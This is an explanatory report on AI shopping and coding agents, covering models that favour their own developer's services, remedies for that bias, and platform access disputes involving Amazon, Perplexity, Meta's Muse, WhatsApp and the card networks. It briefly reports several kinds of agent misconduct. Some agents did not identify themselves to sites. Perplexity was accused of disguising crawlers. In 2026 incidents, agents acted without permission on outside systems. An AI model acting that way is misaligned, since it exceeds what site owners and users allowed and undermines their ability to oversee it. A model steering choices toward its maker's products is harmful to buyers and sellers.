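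Some models favour their own developer's products. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming tasks that required an outside service, such as file storage or speech recognition, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others could all supply. They compared ten models linked to one of these suppliers with three from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no such link. The comparison matters because any model might choose Amazon for storage simply for its popularity there.

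When asked for a single piece of code, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the unlinked models did. When it built a ten-file project as an agent, the gap grew to 39.2 points. If its first file used a Google service, it chose Google for unrelated later tasks about 90% of the time. All seven linked models that Catal and colleagues tested as agents favoured the services they were linked to, at least to some degree, and listing the alternatives in the request didn't consistently reduce this bias.

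Catal and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of intent. The test included only large suppliers, so it did not measure how a start-up would fare against them. But one task was to choose a hosted language model. If coding agents tend to build their own developer's models into other people's software, a new AI developer has to overcome a preference that no site owner or user chose.

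A model that favours its own name doesn't necessarily favour work labelled with it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. But in *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four evaluators (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) gave cybersecurity plans no higher scores on average across 108 comparisons when the plans were labelled with the evaluator's own name.

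### Remedies that researchers have tried

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore position | Position effects largely remained | Allouah and colleagues |
| Warn the model about sales language | Changed the choices of one model in five | *Advertising to Agents* |
| Hide website names and addresses | Favoured sites' advantage fell by 5.8 points, avoided sites' disadvantage by 5.9 | Song and colleagues |
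| Add a missing price to both listings | Favoured sites' share fell by 3 to 28 points | Song and colleagues |
| Tell the model that the avoided retailer is usually cheap | Favoured sites' share fell by 7 to 23 points | Song and colleagues |
| Retrain on examples where neither retailer is usually better | Amazon's share against rivals fell from 54–63% to 50–52% | Song and colleagues |
| List the suitable tools, then pick one at random | Close to an even split in most groups shown | Blankenstein and colleagues |

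General instructions to be fair had little effect. The fifth remedy worked, but only by replacing one bias with another, and it requires knowing in advance which retailer the model avoids. Supplying the missing price is a better fix because the model no longer has to fill the gap with assumptions about the seller. A new shop can do this itself by publishing complete product data.

Hiding names would help honest and fraudulent newcomers equally. A familiar retailer's name may provide useful information about refunds and delivery that a listing leaves out, so a shopping agent should probably compare products without names first and then check the sellers.

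Shuffling the options takes little effort and is fair to everyone on average. It doesn't improve any single choice, since a model biased toward the top row will still pick from it, but no seller can count on being listed there.

Picking at random among suitable tools is the most useful remedy for the cold start. Blankenstein and colleagues had a small model list the tools that could handle a request, and software then picked one at random. The list almost never included an unsuitable tool, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. With five suitable tools, a newcomer would get a fifth of the requests, so it would take about 410 requests to reach the 82 flawless jobs in the earlier example.

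Random choice ignores differences in quality, which did not matter in *BiasBusters* because its tools were equivalent by design. But choosing at random between the earlier example's incumbent, with an estimated success rate of 0.978, and an untried agent at 0.80 would add about nine failures per 100 jobs compared with always choosing the incumbent. Sending a small fixed share of requests to newcomers would add far fewer.

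The obvious remedy for bias toward first offers is for the marketplace to hold back all offers until several have arrived, so that the assistant has to compare them. Bansal and colleagues did not test this.

### When many buyers use the same model

A model used by millions of shoppers applies the same brand preference to all of them, whereas one shopper who always buys a familiar brand has little effect on the market because other shoppers know different brands. Nobody has measured how this affects newcomers in a real market, so the consequences below are inferences, though researchers have tested several steps in the reasoning.

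Models tend to agree. For ten of the 12 websites Song and colleagues examined most closely, no model favoured the site while another avoided it. Most of the models in *BiasBusters* favoured the same tools. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that AI models' choices were much more alike than people's when nothing rewarded agreement. Use is also concentrated, at least in programming. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) attributed more than 80% of adoption to four coding agents (Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot).

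Suppose five models each serve a fifth of the buyers, and each has a 30% chance of choosing a given newcomer. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five reject the newcomer is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they always choose alike, it is 70%. The expected share of buyers is 30% either way, but the newcomer is more likely to get no customers when the models choose alike, and it needs those first customers to start a record.

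Differences between models therefore help newcomers. When an invented brand had the smallest rating advantage that Chu and Hou tested, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude Sonnet. Such a brand could get started if shoppers used a mix of the three, but would struggle if nearly all of them used Claude Sonnet. Amplifying also found that the same questions about developer tools produced different choices in English and Chinese.

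A shared model also makes the market less stable, for incumbents as well as newcomers. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues saw market shares in their mock shop change substantially, and the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one. A seller that had done nothing wrong could lose much of its business overnight because of a developer's routine update, and would have nobody to appeal to.

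A 2021 theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, summarised in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), shows that everyone can end up worse off by adopting the same algorithm, even one that beats each party's alternative, because they all make the same mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the danger there is not grave. But newcomers could still bear most of the loss, because the limit applies only to the total.

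*When Shippers Become Algorithms* also simulated a freight market in which AI models hired the carriers. On the first day, the models made extremely similar choices. Prices, capacity and ratings then changed in response, and whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's rules. A popular AI agent is much less limited by capacity than a popular carrier, so capacity limits may not break up such agreement in the market for agents as they could in freight.

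Concentration could also give a company a reason to test newcomers. If its assistant places a tenth of all orders, the company can use what it learns about an unknown seller on every later order. Unlike the individual buyers on oDesk, it might therefore profit from sending some purchases to newcomers. Bansal and colleagues kept their market static, so their assistants could not learn from earlier purchases, but they suggest repeated markets as an extension.

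## Amazon, WhatsApp and the card networks: who may act on someone else's platform

An AI assistant can try an unknown seller only if the platform where that seller trades lets the assistant in. The largest platforms now build their own assistants, so the company that judges an outside agent may also compete with it. Amazon has blocked shopping agents from Perplexity and Meta, and Meta shut other companies' chatbots out of WhatsApp. Visa and Mastercard, which decide whose agents may pay by card, are a useful comparison because they don't sell general-purpose assistants.

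A platform may refuse an agent because of its conduct, because nobody has approved it yet, or because it threatens the platform's own business. Owners usually cite conduct. One way to test that reason is to ask whether the platform would admit an agent that had corrected the stated fault.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. The digital rights group EFF gives the example of a shopper who asks Comet for the best price on a 24-pack of toilet paper and, if happy with the result, has it place the order. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the shopper's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Amazon receives requests only from the shopper's own computer.

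Amazon objected that the Assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms of service. In late 2025 it sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Amazon then sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

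| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | A district court bars the Assistant from customers' Amazon accounts |
| By 17 March | Appeals judges suspend the order while they consider it |
| 4 August | Three appeals judges throw out the order and return the case to the district court |
| 10 September | The appeals court rejects Amazon's further bid to restore the order |

The two courts disagreed about whose permission mattered. The district court held that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation, whatever the customers had agreed to. The appeals judges first asked who had accessed Amazon's computers. The federal law applies to "whoever" does so without authorisation, and they read that word as referring to a person. They considered the Assistant a tool that the customer had used to access the shop.

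Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the judges treated the case differently from an older one in which a company's own systems had sent messages directly on Facebook, because Perplexity's servers communicated only with the shopper's computer. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

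McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also feared Amazon's reading of the law could expose its customers to criminal liability for using an agent. Amazon still asked the full court to reconsider, and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

The ruling concerns only the hacking laws and the preliminary order, so it doesn't establish a general right to shop by agent. The judges left open claims based on contract or other wrongs, and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon might now pursue the customers instead. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet, so Amazon can keep trying to detect and block it.

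Even so, small developers now have less reason to fear that a large website will use the hacking laws to stop an agent that works through the customer's computer. The legal risk is greater for an agent that runs in the cloud and contacts a shop directly, and for one that acts more independently.

Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban aimed to stifle AI rivals, while Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon's complaint that Comet did not identify itself does concern conduct. EFF argues that broad readings of the hacking law harm competition, but a site that cannot tell agents from people cannot apply any rule to agents, lenient or strict. Perplexity could have fixed this quickly by labelling its requests, though Amazon's next actions suggest that labels would not have been enough.

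### Meta's Muse and Amazon's own agents

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can check email, book reservations and buy things for its user. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely, and blocked Muse after Meta declined. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026).

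Amazon said that Muse was capturing customers' credentials and shopping without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Meta had said that Muse kept passwords in secure storage that the AI model never saw. Both accounts could be true, since Meta's systems can hold a password that its model never reads, though TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) treats them as partly contradictory. A shop has good reason to worry when another company stores its customers' passwords, however carefully.

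Amazon's spokesman said more generally that outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Any developer can meet the first condition by identifying its agent, but the second requires Amazon's consent. Amazon had asked Meta to leave the shop out altogether, so if Meta had labelled its agent honestly, Amazon would only have learned which agent to turn away.

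Amazon has commercial reasons to withhold consent. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, nearly 10% of its yearly revenue. An agent that goes straight to a product could bypass the advertisements. People familiar with the talks told Herrera that Amazon also worried about the quality of the search results Muse would show and about weakening its relationship with customers.

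None of this is bias against newcomers in the usual sense, because Muse belongs to one of the largest companies in the world. Users have also reported that OpenAI's Dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from Instinct couldn't use Amazon. If those reports are right, Amazon favours itself and treats established and new developers alike.

Amazon has several products to favour. Alexa for Shopping answers questions and helps customers buy, Buy for Me places orders on other companies' websites, and Shop Direct shows goods that only outside merchants sell. Thompson (2026), in *Amazon's Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, thinks Shop Direct could increase competition in AI shopping but says it raises questions about merchants' control of their data. In January 2026, some online retailers complained that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. They could opt out afterwards, but that is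 a weaker form of consent than Amazon demands from Meta.

The firewall from Amazon's cloud business lets verified agents into customers' websites by default, so a small shop that uses it may accept agents that Amazon's own shop refuses. This makes it harder to believe that Amazon considers identified agents too dangerous to admit, although a shop that stores millions of payment cards faces larger risks than most websites.

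On 23 September, days after it blocked Muse, Amazon announced a plugin that gives AI tools access to its assistant for sellers. The plugin launched first with Quick, Amazon's own assistant, and in beta with Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*), so a merchant can run an Amazon business from Claude (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents*).

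The seller's agent doesn't bypass advertisements, so Amazon loses little by admitting it. Claude was also an easy first choice because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. That doesn't prove favouritism, since many businesses already use Claude and a trial has to start with some agent. But an unknown developer with an equally good assistant for sellers would still have to wait for the next round.

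### What a deal with Amazon would mean for others

By late November Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss ending the block. The main points included how to handle search results and advertising. The people who spoke to Herrera expected any deal to need approval from both chief executives. Amazon's Andy Jassy said that month that outside shopping agents would have to provide a "fair exchange of value".

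Some payment may be reasonable, since Amazon pays to run the shop and advertising covers part of the cost. But a start-up may be unable to afford a price that Meta can pay. Meta has its own advertising income and can lose money on Muse while it gains users, whereas a small developer has to recover the fee from its subscribers. A start-up could also spend months trying to find someone at Amazon to negotiate with.

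Jassy told investors in October that few customers were buying with outside shopping agents because the experience was "still not great". Amazon's blocks are part of the reason, since an agent is less useful if it cannot open the largest online shop. Low demand for outside agents is therefore poor evidence that excluding them does little harm.

Four other retailers, Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, let Meta's Muse buy from their sites, according to a Verge article quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Muse had been available for only weeks, so it can't have had much of a track record with any of them. But it had Meta's name and an audience that passed 10 million people in the United States and Canada by October. A retailer may want those customers whatever it thinks of Muse's reliability. An equally careful agent from an unknown company would have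 had much less to offer.

Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, has opened those shops to AI agents. This may matter more to small developers than any single deal, because they can reach many shops without negotiating with each one. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that agents could handle 10% to 20% of American online shopping by 2030, worth $190 billion to $385 billion. Developers that gain access early could collect much of the experience and reviews that later arrivals will need.

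### WhatsApp

Companies use WhatsApp's business interface to exchange messages with customers. An airline might use it to send boarding passes and run a chatbot that answers questions about luggage. Developers of general-purpose assistants used the same interface to let people message their chatbots.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar companies whose main product was an AI assistant. The rule took full effect in January 2026. An airline could still run a chatbot, because AI was incidental to its main service. OpenAI and Microsoft said that ChatGPT and Copilot would leave WhatsApp. The only general assistant with a secure place there was Meta AI, which Meta had built into the app.

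The rule also affected start-ups, including The Interaction Company, which makes an assistant called Poke. The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* names the company alongside another firm, Agentik. A start-up that offered its assistant mainly through WhatsApp lost its main route to customers, whereas ChatGPT's users could open its own app.

Meta justified the rule by saying that chatbots strained systems designed for businesses to serve their customers. That could well be true, since an assistant that people consult all day sends far more messages than an airline. But heavy traffic would justify a limit on messages, or a charge to cover their cost, for any company that sends too many. Meta's rule instead depended on what a company sold, so a small assistant with a few hundred users lost access while an airline with millions of passengers kept it.

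Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had added its assistant to WhatsApp, and in November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy during the investigation because it feared serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission opened its own competition case that month.

Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors". She gave no figures. If a platform charged five cents per reply, for example, a user who gets 20 replies a day would cost the developer $1 a day, or $30 a month, which is more than many AI subscriptions bring in. Meta would pay no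 such fee to an outside company for Meta AI's replies.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026) describes it as the Commission's first such interim order since 2019.

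Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would use a paid product for free, which it called "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Meta has a point about OpenAI, which is large enough not to need a subsidy and will probably gain more users from the order than Poke will. But excluding large rivals from the order would have left Meta AI facing only the weakest competitors.

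The claim about paying is less convincing. The full decision, which the Commission published in October, restores the earlier conditions, including free service messages, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A service message is a reply to a customer who has written first. Most of a chatbot's messages are service messages, so the order gives developers back what they had before October 2025 rather than a new privilege.

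The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified the ban. It is still investigating and has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law. The evidence so far suggests that Meta excluded the assistants mainly because they were rivals. Meta did not accuse them of misconduct, and neither good behaviour nor experience would have let them back in.

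In the American case, Perplexity's win took one legal tool away from Amazon, but a developer that wants to serve Amazon's customers still needs Amazon to tolerate its agent. In the European case, the Commission required Meta to open its platform on stated terms. This kind of decision is far more useful to a start-up, which can plan around the terms. It also carries more risk for the authority, which has to decide what a fair price is and revisit the decision if chatbot traffic grows.

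### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard operate the networks that connect a shopper's bank with a shop's bank. In April 2025 both announced programmes that let AI agents pay with customers' cards; Mastercard's is called Agent Pay. That October, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps shops tell approved agents from unwanted bots.

Both build on Web Bot Auth signatures, which prove identity, and the card networks add their approval. Under Visa's protocol, the shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens its traffic, looks up the agent's public key in a directory. The signed message indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and can include information that helps the shop recognise the customer.

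Mastercard's programme also protects the card number by giving the agent a token, a substitute number tied to that agent and to the customer's permission. A stolen token should be useless to another agent. Mastercard can also recognise from the token that an agent made the purchase, which helps when a customer disputes it.

An agent cannot join either card network's programme just by following the published format. Mastercard said at launch that agents must register and pass verification before they make payments. Visa likewise approves agents before shops can rely on its directory. A start-up could not learn from the technical instructions whether it would qualify, and the launch announcements gave little detail on what an applicant had to prove, how long approval would take or how many applicants the companies expected to refuse.

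The card networks' first partners were mostly well known. Visa's list in April 2025 included Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Perplexity, Samsung and Stripe. Mastercard named Microsoft and IBM, along with payment companies. Approval depends heavily on which gatekeeper a developer asks. Visa accepted Perplexity as a partner several months before Cloudflare removed it from the verified list and Amazon sued it.

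Small developers seem able to reach Visa's network either directly or through another company. Visa said in December 2025 that more than 20 agents and "agent enablers" were connecting directly to its programme, and that more than 30 partners were building in its test environment. An enabler is a company that links other firms' agents to the network. Visa's early partners included start-ups such as Skyfire and Nekuda, so direct entry was not limited to large companies. But those start-ups specialise in payments. A two-person company whose agent plans holidays will probably find it easier to work through an enabler or an established payment processor.

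A developer that works through an approved intermediary can start sooner, but it pays the intermediary and builds less of a record under its own name, much like a company that sends its mail through an established service. If the intermediary loses its approval, honest agents that depend on it may lose theirs too.

If the card networks refuse an agent, it would be because the agent lacks standing. That reason is easier to defend for payments than for reading web pages, because an agent that misuses a card can cost a shopper hundreds of dollars in seconds, and someone has to bear the loss when the shopper disputes the charge. The networks also earn money when people pay by card and do not sell an assistant that a start-up could displace, so they have less reason than Amazon or Meta to keep a good agent out.

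The card networks have an interest in making their own approval the normal requirement. Agents can pay through x402 without a card network, and a shop that accepted only agents approved by Visa or Mastercard would turn those customers away. Publishing the approval criteria and refusal rates would help outsiders judge whether the process protects cardholders or the networks' position. At the moment, outsiders can see which partners joined, but not who applied and failed.

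### Do the largest developers deserve more trust?

These rules could entrench the largest developers even if nobody intends to exclude start-ups. Platforms negotiate first with companies that bring many users or already have a commercial relationship with them. The largest developers can pay access fees out of other income, hire lawyers for a year of hearings and wait while a regulator investigates. Each agreement also gives them customers and data, which make them more attractive to the next platform.

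Ribera argued for acting early because, in fast-moving markets, "competition can be lost long before a final decision" (The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026). An assistant that spends two years outside WhatsApp or Amazon may run out of money before it wins its case. The Italian authority had reached a similar view six months earlier. Both statements concern exclusion by a platform that sells a rival assistant, so they don't show that ordinary verification has the same effect.

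Supporters of stricter admission can reply that an established developer has more to lose. It has a name it can't easily change, money to compensate people and offices where a court can find it. A new company might disappear after a few months.

This argument depends heavily on the platform. Suppose an agent's operator would earn $1 million by misusing customers' accounts, and the platform has a 10% chance of discovering it. If the platform removed them, a large developer would lose $50 million in business and a start-up would lose $200,000.

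| Operator | Chance of removal once caught | Expected loss from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, strict platform | 100% | $5,000,000 |
| Large developer, reluctant platform | 10% | $500,000 |
| Start-up | 100% | $20,000 |

Only the large developer on the strict platform expects to lose more than the $1 million it could gain. If the platform hesitates to remove a popular agent, the large developer's size no longer deters it from misuse. The start-up is the riskier partner if the platform gives it unlimited access. But if the platform limited a new agent's access so that misuse could earn only $10,000, the start-up would expect to lose twice what it could gain. A new agent's lack of standing is therefore a sound reason to give it lower limits at first, but a weaker reason to refuse it altogether.

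Reputation also works better against deliberate cheating than against accidents. A developer may want its agent to obey the rules and still fail to make it do so. A developer with more to lose has reason to test more carefully, but its agent may still break the rules. During 2026, agents from leading AI developers acted without permission on outside websites and systems while their developers were testing or using them internally.

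Those incidents tested whether gatekeepers would treat the largest developers as they had treated smaller ones. Many websites tightened their rules that autumn. The Verge reported in October that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab were blocking agents from customers' accounts over security concerns, and that Delta was preventing them from booking tickets. Yelp said that it admitted only agents that paid for its data licensing programme. Users also found that their agents could no longer open some sites, such as Cars.com and Amtrak.

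These blocks affected agents from OpenAI, Meta and xAI as well as smaller companies, so being well known did not guarantee access. But the reasons the Verge reported were general security, site policy and payment, and none referred to the incidents. Banks still had reason to be cautious, since an agent with access to an account might send money to the wrong person.

No gatekeeper appears to have removed a large developer's agents from a trusted list because of what happened. Cloudflare moved closer to OpenAI, and on 15 October it described how the two companies were working together to help AI systems find useful pages and make fewer wasted requests (Cloudflare, 2026). That work could benefit website owners, who pay to serve those requests, but it is separate from deciding which bots count as verified.

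The comparison with Perplexity isn't exact. Cloudflare removed Perplexity after accusing it of deliberately disguising its crawlers to get around websites' wishes, while the 2026 incidents involved agents that did things their developers had not intended. A gatekeeper could reasonably punish deliberate evasion more severely. It could also reasonably see an agent that its own developer failed to control as the larger danger to the sites it protects, and in that case the trusted lists should have changed.
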